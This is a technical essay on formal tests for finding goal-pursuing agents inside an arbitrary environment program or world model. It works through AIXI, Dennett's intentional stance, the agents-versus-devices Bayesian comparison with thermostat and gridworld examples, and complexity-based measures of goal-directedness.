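# Recognizing agents inside an arbitrary environment program or learned world model

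## The problem: a program that contains agents but does not label them

An environment program, also called a computable hypothesis, is a program that computes or predicts how a world unfolds. It might compute the motion of a few balls on a table or, in principle, a city with all its inhabitants. The city would contain people, animals and machines that pursue goals. But the program is a list of instructions and its state is a string of bits, and neither has labels showing which bits make up a shopkeeper and which make up her shop. The problem, which belongs to the theory of intelligent agents, is to state a formal test that finds the goal-pursuing parts of any such program and identifies their goals.

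Someone watching the city on a screen would immediately recognize the inhabitants by their faces and movements. A general test can't rely on these cues, because another program may compute a world without faces or anything that looks like space. Researchers have instead proposed testing whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than a list of reactions does, how hard the system's success would be to match, or whether its behaviour adapts when the world around it changes. Most of these tests start with a system whose inputs and outputs somebody has already marked, but neither an arbitrary program nor a trained neural network comes with those marks.

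### The agent outside the program

The theory of universal artificial intelligence states the problem precisely, starting with a rule for weighting environment programs. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) restates Ray Solomonoff's 1964 question of how a learner should predict a sequence of bits that could come from any computable source. An environment is any Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory) that writes bits to an output tape. Each machine gets the weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to specify it to a fixed universal machine, which can run any other machine's program. A machine that takes ten more bits to specify than another therefore starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight. After each observation, the learner discards every machine that did not write the observed bit. The probability it gives to the next bit being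 1 is the share of the remaining weight on machines that write 1 next. This weighted sum of all computable hypotheses is called the Solomonoff mixture, and its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable distribution generates the data.

The weights are based on description length, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes these lengths by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. The constant hardly matters for an object as complex as a city, but it can outweigh everything else in the comparison for an object as simple as a thermostat. Any claim that a thermostat's goal is "simpler" than its mechanism therefore depends on the choice of machine.

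In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes AIXI, the ideal agent he built on this mixture. The agent and environment are two Turing machines, p and q, that share two tapes. In each cycle, p writes an action, q reads it and writes back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, and p reads the percept. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. AIXI takes the place of p and does not know which q it faces. It assigns a sequence of percepts, given a sequence of its own actions, a probability proportional to the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs that would output those percepts in response to those actions. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it serves as a standard rather than a program anyone can run. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a recent restatement, notes that other agents may earn more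 than AIXI in a particular environment, but none earns more on average under the universal prior.

AIXI receives observations through one of the two shared tapes and acts through the other. These tapes are its interface, and the construction fixes them in advance. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. Wyeth and Hutter also analyse joint AIXI, a variant that looks for one set of rules to explain both actions and percepts. This variant also receives its history as an alternating sequence of actions and percepts, so the interface is still part of the set-up.

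Any agent other than AIXI is part of the environment program q. Hutter remarks that humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, which places them inside q, and no tape in the construction begins or ends at a human. Some program in the mixture may predict AIXI's percepts very well because it computes, among much else, what the humans are about to do, and AIXI can use those predictions without any notion of a human or an agent. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the mixture leaves out environments that contain another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable in the sense that the class requires. Wyeth and Hutter discuss a larger class of hypotheses that includes these environments, but it does not label the agents in them either.

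### Who needs a detector

AIXI doesn't need a method for recognizing agents, because its goal arrives as a number on the input tape. A system does need one when its goal concerns somebody else. Suppose a system has learned, by prediction alone, a good world model of a town (a world model is whatever a learner uses to represent and predict its surroundings), and its designers now want it to give the townspeople what they prefer. The model may contain nothing labelled as a person or a preference. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own world, uses the term "value learning" for a similar task, in which a capable successor learns the goals of a less intelligent and inconsistent predecessor. The successor must first know which part of the world the predecessor is. The designers could avoid the search by wiring a reward channel to the system,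 but then, as Soares observes of Hutter's set-up, the system would try to maximize its sensory rewards, which is a different aim from serving the town.

An ethical theory can also need a way to detect agents. Preference utilitarianism holds that one should satisfy preferences to the greatest total degree. Economists have formalized it, but Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, objects that their versions start with a list of agents and a utility function for each, which the physical world does not supply. He formulates the theory in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells whose states change together by a fixed rule. His snapshot of one shows a pattern of filled and empty squares in which neither the agents nor their preferences are obvious. The theory then has to specify which objects count as agents and what utility function each has. Mistakes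 here matter morally, because a detector that is too strict leaves someone's preferences out of the total, and one that is too lax includes objects such as pebbles.

The theory of learning also needs a way to tell whether a program contains a given agent. An agent that is part of its world should presumably consider only worlds that could contain it, and almost no Turing machine does. Soares asks what it means for a machine to "embed" an algorithm and reports that intuitions about this have been hard to formalize. That question concerns a known algorithm. The detector's task is harder in one respect, because it must recognize agents whose algorithms nobody has specified.

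### Cutting out, scoring and reading off

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history of observations and actions. A utility function represents a goal by assigning a number to outcomes or histories. The kind of history it uses affects which goals it can express. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines utility over what the system itself has observed and done, while Oesterheld defines it over the whole history of the world. If a woman wants her grandchildren to prosper after her death, her goal concerns the history of the world, and no function of her own observations expresses it exactly.

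The boundary separates what counts as the candidate from what counts as its surroundings. The interface lies on the boundary but may not include everything that crosses it. Soares gives an example in which this difference decides the outcome. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or it can crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires a very large computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The heat comes from the agent's computation rather than from an action on any output channel, so a model that includes only the channels cannot represent the danger.

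A detector must first choose a candidate subprocess (a part of what the program computes), along with its boundary and interface. It must then score how well the candidate qualifies as an agent and determine the candidate's goal.

Existing methods tend to solve part of this problem and assume the rest is already solved. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques that infer a reward function from behaviour, assumes that the system has a goal. Orseau and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on inferring people's intentions, and their own test computes a probability that a system is an agent. For simplicity, they assume "a clearly identified system" with given inputs and outputs, so someone must already have separated the system from its environment. Anyone free to choose what counts as an observation and what counts as an action can make a dull process look purposeful,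 so a score means little until something limits that choice.

### The stone, the thermostat and the chess computer

Much of the thinking about the score goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its physical makeup and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one predicts that it will do what it was built to do, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, decides what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act to further its desires in light of its beliefs. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the full sense.

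Orseau and colleagues retell three of Dennett's examples to compare the stances. Newton's laws directly give the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves unexplained why it follows a parabola and not some other path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is easier to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues use the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state. The network reacts to the board without searching through future moves, so the intentional stance can be useful even for a purely reactive mechanism.

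A good test should reject both the stone and the lectern. Dennett raises the lectern as an objection to his own view, since one could describe it as a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He replies that we learn nothing from this description, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The test should rate the thermostat as borderline, which is easier if it returns a degree of agency rather than a yes or no. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argues for graded measures of intelligence, a related case, on the ground that any threshold would be arbitrary.

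The test should also accept a human being. This is hard because humans forget things, tire, and hold contradictory beliefs. A test that required the best possible action at every step would miss every person in the city. Dennett concedes that in cases of self-deception there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes, but he thinks this doesn't defeat the intentional stance, because the stance still works as well as it does. A detector would likewise have to allow for error, but not so much that it counts the stone as an agent.

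Dennett's reply about the lectern appeals to predictive power, but whoever holds an environment program can run it and predict everything it determines without taking any stance. Dennett considers Martians in this position, who predict the stock market particle by particle, and argues that they would still miss something objective. If a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. A Martian who does not see this has missed a real pattern. So an intentional description has to be useful to the holder of a program for some reason other than ignorance of the physics. It might be much shorter than the mechanical description, or it might still hold when the details change.

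Finally, the answer should not depend on how the program is written. Renaming the variables or translating the code into another language does not change the world it computes, so a test whose answer changes is responding to the programmer's style. It is less clear whether the answer should also stay the same when two programs produce the same behaviour by different computations. One program might produce a shopkeeper's movements by simulating her deliberations, while another might read the same movements from a stored table. Arguably, only the first contains a shopkeeper, but a test based only on behaviour cannot distinguish them.

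### A world with one thermostat

A small example world makes these demands concrete. Its temperature is a whole number that starts at 0. At each step, the temperature rises by 1 if a heater is on and falls by 1 if it is off. A controller reads the temperature and switches the heater on ("heats") at 2 or below and off ("cools") at 3 or above. The temperature rises from 0 to 3 in the first three steps, then alternates between 2 and 3. After the tenth step, it is 2.

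| Temperature when the controller acts | Action | Times in ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | heat | 1 |
| 1 | heat | 1 |
| 2 | heat | 4 |
| 3 | cool | 4 |

When the controller is written as a separate procedure, as it is here, it is easy to separate from the rest of the program. It takes in a temperature and outputs a heater setting. But a shorter program computes the same temperatures forever by adding 1 if the temperature is 2 or less and subtracting 1 otherwise. That program has no heater or controller, only what looks like a peculiar law of nature, so we can't use it to ask what would happen if the heater stuck.

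Identifying the controller's goal is no easier. Suppose the goal is to keep the temperature as close as possible to some target. If the target is 2.5, each of the ten actions is the single best one. If the target is 2 or 3, all ten are still among the best, although for either target the opposite action would have been just as good on four of the steps. Nothing in the arithmetic makes the number a temperature, either. Dennett points out that the same mechanism, attached to other equipment, would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

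## Comparing an agent description with a device description

The thermostat's ten actions fit the goal of staying near 2.5 degrees and a rule that switches the heater at a threshold equally well. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg propose to decide between such descriptions by calculating how probable the observed actions would be if the system were a device, meaning a system described directly by its input-output rule, and how probable they would be if it were an agent pursuing some goal. Bayes' rule then turns these two probabilities into a probability that the system is an agent.

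The method takes the system and its interface as given. At each step t, the system receives an input x_t and returns an output y_t, each from a finite set.

### The two mixtures

A device is any function that gives a probability to each possible next output after every history of inputs and outputs. Since nobody knows in advance which device is at work, Orseau and colleagues average over a whole class of them. If device d has prior weight w_d, and the weights add up to 1, the class as a whole gives the observed outputs y the probability

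M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x).

Devices that predict the outputs badly soon contribute almost nothing to this sum, and the good predictors dominate it.

The agent mixture has the same form, but with goals in place of rules. Each utility function u assigns every history a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent uses a model of the environment to find the best actions, which are those with the highest expected total of present and discounted future utility. The model may be the true environment or, if the agent starts out ignorant of its surroundings, a mixture of possible environments that it updates as it learns. The agent may also make mistakes. It takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε, called the noise level, choosing uniformly at random within either group.

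A goal and a noise level together give a probability for every action. Orseau and colleagues use a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, but instead of reporting the likeliest goal, they add up the probabilities over all the goals:

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x),

where π_u is the probability of the actions under goal u after averaging over noise levels. They give the two mixtures equal prior weight, so the posterior is

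P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The averaging over noise has a neat closed form. Suppose that there are only two actions, that exactly one is best at each step, and that the system took the best action on T⁺ of T steps. For a fixed ε, these actions have probability (1 − ε)^T⁺ · ε^(T − T⁺). If every ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average over ε is

1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)],

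where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. A flawless run of ten steps has probability 1/11, and a run with four errors has probability 1/(11 × 210). For larger sets of actions, one also divides by the number of best actions at each step where the system took one of them, and by the number of remaining actions at every other step.

Dividing by the number of tied actions matters because a utility function that gives every history the same number makes any behaviour optimal. With the division, that function predicts random choice among the actions, so it gives ten thermostat steps a probability of only 1/(11 × 1024). The division also helps distinguish between the thermostat's possible targets. With a target of 2, the two actions tie at four of the ten steps, so its likelihood is 1/16 of the likelihood for a target of 2.5.

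### Six runs in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, and the method scores the path.

The device description uses 24 contexts, each combining the kind of cell in front of the triangle (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) with the triangle's last move. A device may have any probabilities for the four moves in each context, and all settings are equally likely beforehand. There are 4^24 deterministic devices alone. If the triangle visits a context n times and always makes the same move there, those moves together have probability 6 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)]. The first move has probability 1/4 because nothing is yet known about the context, and later moves become easier to predict.

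The agent description has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else. Each score below is a negative log likelihood, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the moves. A lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

| Run | Device | Agent |
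| --- | --- | --- |
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The direct path to the magenta balloon favours the agent description by about 940 to 1, while the wasteful path to the blue balloon favours it by almost 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the thirty wasted steps. A longer path also gives the two descriptions more moves on which to differ.

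Circling clearly favours the device description. The agent mixture predicts the circle worse than guessing evenly among four moves, which would score 34.66 over 25 steps.

The wall-following result is less informative than its large gap suggests. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that the impression of agency fades once one has the simple rule of turning at a wall. Yet avoiding walls is not among the four goals in the agent mixture. The experiment shows that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, and leaves open how the rule would have fared against the goal that an observer would actually propose. (The paper's reported posterior for this run also corresponds to a gap of 17.24, where its own likelihoods give 25.46. The device wins either way.)

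In the fifth run, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. A description of an agent with a single fixed goal fits this path very badly, with a score of 92.14, which is worse than the device description's score. Orseau and colleagues therefore use a switching prior, which lets the goal change. At step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise changes. The probabilities of never changing multiply to 1/(T + 1) over T steps, so the penalty for an agent that keeps the same goal is only about 3.4 points over 30 steps. The penalty for a change at step 20 is about 4.4 points. Despite these penalties, allowing for changes improved the score by almost 62 points in this run. The switching prior does not combine well with the closed form for noise, so for this run they averaged over 50 fixed noise levels from 0 to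 1.

The posterior only compares the two descriptions, so one also has to look at the likelihoods to tell whether both are bad. In the random run, the posterior for "device" is 0.92, yet blind guessing would score 138.63, better than either mixture. Orseau and colleagues also say that random behaviour is difficult to explain as either an agent's or a device's.

The comparison is also uneven because the agent's planning uses the triangle's position on the grid, whereas a device responds only to the cell in front and the last move. A rule such as "turn left at the third junction" is mechanical, but it is not in the device class if the third junction looks like the first. Some of the evidence for agency on the balloon runs may therefore be evidence only that the triangle's moves depend on its position. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) points out that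 the method has been tested only in small gridworlds.

### Scoring the thermostat

The thermostat world is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of device class. Over ten steps, the controller heated once at 0, once at 1 and four times at 2, and cooled four times at 3.

Suppose a device has a fixed probability of heating at each temperature, and all values of that probability are equally likely beforehand. If the device encounters a temperature n times and always does the same thing there, the probability of those actions is 1/(n + 1). The likelihood of the device description is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/100.

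The agent description has four equally weighted goals, which are to keep the temperature as close as possible to 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5. All ten actions are best for a target of 2.5, which gives 1/11. The four actions at temperature 2 are errors for a target of 1.5, and the four at temperature 3 are errors for targets of 3.5 and 4.5. These three goals each give 1/(11 × 210), and the average over all four goals is about 0.0231. The posterior for "agent" is 0.0231 / (0.0231 + 0.01), or about 0.70.

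Suppose the agents stay the same, but the device class now consists of four rules, each of which heats at temperatures up to a threshold (1, 2, 3 or 4) and cools above it. Each rule fails at random, with the same prior on ε as the agents. The rule with threshold 2 prescribes exactly the actions that are best for a target of 2.5, and the other three rules match the other three targets. The two mixtures therefore give the same probability to every possible run, so the posterior stays at exactly 0.5 however long the system is observed.

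With free heating probabilities, by contrast, the posterior for "agent" rises with longer observation, to 0.96 after 100 steps and more than 0.99 after 1,000, although the thermostat only alternates between 2 and 3. For any even number of steps T from four upwards, the device likelihood is exactly 1/T², while the agent likelihood shrinks only about as fast as 1/(4T). The difference arises because the device class has a separate unknown noise level for each of the two temperatures, while an agent has a single noise level for everything it does. Dennett considered the thermostat a borderline case, and only the threshold rules reproduce that judgement.

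Xu and Rivera use another baseline. They compare the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it with the probability of getting the same policy from a uniform draw over policies. If the thermostat's goals and devices are both noise-free, one goal in four and one policy in sixteen produce the observed behaviour, which gives the agent description a posterior of 0.8. A uniform draw does not favour simple policies, so a wall-following rule is as unlikely as a jumble of arbitrary moves.

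Xu and Rivera's experiments also show that the comparison depends on the environment. In small generated worlds where actions are deterministic and staying put is always possible, a classifier could tell optimal policies from random ones, mainly because optimal policies stayed put less often. When they randomized where each action might lead, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over the possible policies. In such a world, being optimal for some random reward function hardly distinguishes a policy from any other.

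Someone has to choose the system as well. Suppose the system is the room instead of the controller, with the heater setting as its input, a rise or fall in temperature as its output, and the single goal of warming when the heater is on and cooling when it is off. The room does this on all ten steps, which gives an agent likelihood of 1/11. A device with free probabilities for "heater on" (six steps) and "heater off" (four steps) has likelihood 1/7 × 1/5 = 1/35. The posterior for "agent" is 0.76, which is higher than the thermostat's. Nobody would want to call the room an agent, but the method has no rule for excluding odd choices of system and goal.

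### What counts as a mistake

The treatment of noise has a flaw that can make a thermostat wired backwards look like an agent. Suppose the thermostat cools at 2 or below and heats at 3 or above. Starting at 0, it drives the temperature to −1, −2 and lower without end, and all ten of its actions are wrong for all four targets. But the flat prior on ε includes agents that nearly always do the wrong thing, and when there are only two actions, such an agent predicts the backwards thermostat almost perfectly. Each goal therefore gives the run probability 1/11, the same as for a flawless agent. A device with a free heating probability at each temperature gives the run probability only 1/1024, because all ten temperatures are new. The posterior for "agent" is 0.99.

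Restricting ε to values below one half lowers this posterior to exactly 1/12. The flaw is milder in the gridworld, where knowing that the triangle avoids the best move usually leaves several others. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the difficulty is general. A rational agent that always picks the best action for a reward behaves the same as a perverse agent that always picks the worst action for the opposite reward, and the two explanations are about equally complex. An investigator has to assume that the system is more rational than perverse, because they can't infer this from its behaviour.

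Real mistakes are often systematic. If a woman takes the same wrong turn on her way home every evening, a model with random noise treats each wrong turn as an independent error. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such repeated errors distort inferences about goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) derives its model of imperfect behaviour from the principle of maximum entropy instead of assuming a fixed error rate.

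A mistaken belief can look like a different goal. A thermostat with a target of 2.5 whose sensor reads one degree low will heat up to 3, just as an accurate thermostat with a target of 3.5 would. The general framework lets an investigator give the agent a faulty model of its environment, but in the gridworld experiments the agent is assumed to plan with the true map, and the investigator infers only its goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still calls for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure either one in an AI system.

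### Allowing every program

If the verdict depends on which devices and goals we allow, it seems natural to allow all of them. Orseau and colleagues consider a universal version that includes every computable device, weighted by length as environments are in the Solomonoff mixture. The weighted mixture of devices predicts nearly as well as the best device in it, with an extra loss of at most that device's length in bits. The goals can likewise include every computable utility function, weighted by length. They describe the result as "inverting" AIXI because it infers rewards from actions, whereas AIXI derives actions from rewards.

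But the two classes now overlap almost completely. Consider a program that reads a utility function, plans, and outputs the best actions. Orseau and colleagues call it an interpreter for agents. It takes inputs and returns outputs, so together with any particular utility function it is simply a device. "Whatever wins at Go" is then available as a device description too, at the price of including the planner. A program of some fixed length c can in fact compute the whole agent mixture, so the device mixture contains that program with weight 2^−c, and

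M_d ≥ 2^−c · M_g.

The odds in favour of "agent" can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1, however long anyone watches. If c were 3 bits, the posterior could not rise above 8/9. If c were 1,000 bits, the posterior could come very close to 1, but the evidence would still be capped at 1,000 bits. The value of c depends on the reference machine, and a machine with a built-in planning instruction would make it tiny. The argument requires the planning to be computable, as it is when the environment is known and computable, the horizon is finite and the utilities are simple fractions. AIXI's own planning is not computable, so the argument does not cover an exact inversion of AIXI.

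Evidence for "device" is limited in a similar way. Any deterministic device follows the optimal policy for a utility function that gives 1 when the action is the one the device would have produced, and 0 otherwise. For example, a wall follower can be described as an agent whose only goal is to turn whenever it meets a wall. Armstrong and Mindermann construct this reward for an arbitrary policy and argue that, in any reasonable programming language, turning the policy into the reward adds very little length. If it adds c′ bits, the evidence for a deterministic device is at most c′ bits plus an allowance for noise.

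The allowance comes from the factor 1/(T + 1) that even a flawless agent receives in the closed form. It reaches 10 bits after 1,023 steps and keeps growing very slowly. It levels off if the prior gives nonzero weight to an agent that makes no mistakes. The 50 noise levels in the switching experiment include zero, so the allowance there never exceeds about 5.6 bits.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) reaches a related conclusion without any weights. (Simon McGregor also worked on the agents-and-devices method.) The paper proves that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely optimal way to pursue some goal in some environment, because one can always suppose that the system would lose all hope of success if it acted differently. It calls this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for any attempt to detect agents from behaviour by Bayesian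 means. Its companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

A defender of the Bayesian method can partly answer this, because although the theorem shows that a goal exists for every deterministic behaviour, the method also takes account of how long the goal is to state. Describing AlphaGo's policy network as wanting to produce precisely its own outputs takes as many bits as listing its weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go is short. So length favours the sensible goal over the contrived one, at least for a system that plays close to optimally. It doesn't favour agents over devices by more than a constant, because the interpreter makes the short description available to both. McGregor and his co-authors acknowledge that their framework can't yet be used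 to judge which attributions are better, and they doubt that the contrived beliefs would often help explain a real agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann are less hopeful about using description length. They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions, and look for the shortest pair that reproduces the behaviour exactly. They argue that the shortest pairs include a planner that ignores the reward and lists the behaviour, which amounts to a device description, and a greedy planner with the contrived reward. A realistic pair is longer because it has to encode the person's biases as well as her wishes. They concede that the result fails in some languages, since one could always build a language that encodes the realistic pair as "0". They propose adding assumptions about what people want or how they err, which observing behaviour cannot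 supply.

### Charging for computation time

The interpreter is short, but planning may take a very long time. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider giving the devices a speed prior, a computable relative of Solomonoff's prior that lowers the weight of slow programs. This lowers the interpreter's weight and largely removes the limit on evidence for agency.

This creates the opposite problem, because the agent mixture weights a goal by its length alone and does not penalize planning time. Any slow mechanism can avoid the penalty for its running time if it is described as an agent with a contrived utility that rewards the mechanism's own outputs. Orseau and colleagues recognize that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest a possible correction, which is to give a goal of length ℓ the weight 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, so that each bit of the goal counts twice.

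As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each doubling of running time adds one bit to a device's total, that the planner is 50 bits long and runs for 2^60 steps, and that turning a device into a contrived goal adds 20 bits. The table gives the total for each description in bits, and the better description is the one with the lower total.

| System | As a device | As an agent | As an agent, counting the goal twice |
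| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 100-bit mechanism that runs for 2^40 steps | 140 | 120 | 240 |
| A planner with a 30-bit goal | 140 | 30 | 60 |
| A planner with a 300-bit goal | 410 | 300 | 600 |

Without the correction, the comparison classifies the mechanism as an agent by a margin of 20 bits, or about a million to one. Counting the goal twice fixes this error and still classifies the planner with the short goal as an agent, but it misclassifies the planner with the long goal as a device. With these numbers, it would misclassify any planner whose goal takes more than 110 bits to state, and a human being's wishes are very unlikely to fit within that limit.

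One could instead penalize the agent description for its planning time. Describing a slow mechanism as a goal would then bring no advantage, and long goals would carry no extra penalty. But with the interpreter, a device description's total penalty would again exceed the agent description's by only the interpreter's own 50 bits, so the limit on evidence for agency would return. Leaving planning time unpenalized makes more sense as a fact about the observer, who may have a planner ready to use and find it easier to work out what a goal requires than to trace a mechanism. Orseau and colleagues allow for this by suggesting a prior that depends on the observer's computing power and background knowledge. Two observers with different resources could then watch the same system and properly give it different probabilities of being an agent.

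## Measuring how hard a policy's success is to match

The backwards thermostat could pass for an agent because the Bayesian comparison favors any goal that predicts a system's actions, even if the system always fails to achieve it. Other tests instead measure how well the candidate's policy achieves a given goal and how hard it would be to find another policy that does as well.

### Reward in every computable environment

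Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. K(μ) is the description length of μ, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ, which is at most 1. Each environment sends the reward along with the observations, so it also determines the goal. AIXI is the policy that maximizes this sum.

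A policy that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that records which rewards followed each action and usually repeats the action with the best record. This learner would play chess badly, but it can exploit some regularity in a great many simple environments.

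That ranking is reasonable for general intelligence but unhelpful for finding agents in a program. A chess computer is one of the clearest examples of a system with a goal. A spider in the simulated city may be very good at catching flies and useless almost everywhere else, and we would still want to find it. The formula would also require us to disconnect the spider from its web and attach it to arbitrary environments, which we can do only if we already know its interface.

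The city program also doesn't send the spider a reward. Legg and Hutter concede that, strictly speaking, a reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the universe itself contains no rewards for particular agents. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state, but the goal system is one of the unknowns when detecting agents.

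The score can be the same for every candidate that lacks a reward channel. Suppose a policy's value in each environment is a weighted average of rewards between 0 and 1, and each environment has the same weight as its reverse, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. A candidate that ignores the reward signal behaves the same way in both. If it earns 0.8 in one, it earns 0.2 in the other, so its overall score is exactly 1/2. The thermostat, the stone and Deep Blue would all get the same score as a policy that acts at random.

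The choice of reference machine causes a further problem. For prediction, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they construct an environment that enforces it. This environment behaves just like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 forever.

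Suppose the agent's prior gives this punishing environment a weight of about 99% and the ordinary mixture about 1%. Deviating can then earn at most about 0.01, so the agent keeps doing nothing as long as it expects to earn more than that by obeying. It never discovers its mistake, because the two hypotheses predict the same percepts while it obeys. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. A reference machine that produces it needs only about 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine.

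An AIXI built on such a machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence on the ordinary scale. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine gives that policy nearly the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter also regard their machines as unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a natural one have failed.

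### Charging for the goal

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that doesn't require a reward channel. We can attribute any goal and any beliefs to the candidate, but the measure subtracts points for complicated ones. It still requires knowing the candidate's interface, although a later version doesn't.

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some prior ζ over environments such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility satisfies

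K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is a reference prior, such as the Solomonoff mixture, and D measures in bits how far ζ diverges from it. In words, the simplest policy that does as well must be at least g bits longer than the goal and the beliefs together. A policy is perfectly goal-directed if g has no upper limit, which means no computable policy can match it. Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant, but it can reverse the Legg-Hutter ranking.

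The K(U) term prevents any behaviour from counting as goal-directed just because its goal is defined as that same behaviour. Suppose a policy is a table of a million random instructions, and its goal is to do exactly what the table prescribes. Any policy that does as well must reproduce the table, which takes about a million bits. Without the K(U) term, the table would therefore score about a million, and a policy too irregular for any program to compute would count as perfectly goal-directed. With the term, the table scores close to zero, because stating its goal also takes about a million bits. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* makes the same distinction informally, accepting "human well-being" as a goal but not "the particular policy <x>".

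The short interpreter that limited the Bayesian comparison also limits g. If planning is computable, a program that reads the goal and the beliefs and then plans is itself a policy, only slightly longer than the goal and beliefs combined, so g could never exceed the length of the planner. This bound applies even to a system such as a Go program, where one would hope that the goal is much shorter than any policy that achieves it.

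Kosoy has two answers. In the idealized version, ζ₀ is the Solomonoff mixture, which is uncomputable, so no program can plan perfectly against it. In the realistic version, a policy's complexity includes its length and the time and memory used to run it and to prepare it beforehand, as in training. Complexity grows with the logarithm of each running time, so searching all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as storing n bits.

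This helps because checking whether a goal has been achieved is often much easier than achieving it. Deciding who won a game of Go takes far less time than finding winning moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal of winning has a complexity of 100 bits, including the time needed to check a finished game. If every policy that plays as well as the program needs at least 300 bits, either because it stores a long table or because it runs a slow search, then g is at least 200. The contrived goal of copying the program's own moves would still give a g of about zero.

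The term for beliefs is less effective. The divergence D is large when ζ gives too little weight to possibilities that have substantial weight in ζ₀, but it stays small when ζ only adds a strange possibility. Consider a prior that gives a weight of 1/100 to ζ₀ and the rest to the punishing environment of Leike and Hutter. Its divergence is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, no matter how long the enforced policy is. An agent with these beliefs could have good reason to follow a million random instructions, and it would expect any short policy to do worse. The table would then get a very high g after all. Kosoy meant the divergence to exclude dogmatic beliefs, but as written it doesn't exclude this prior.

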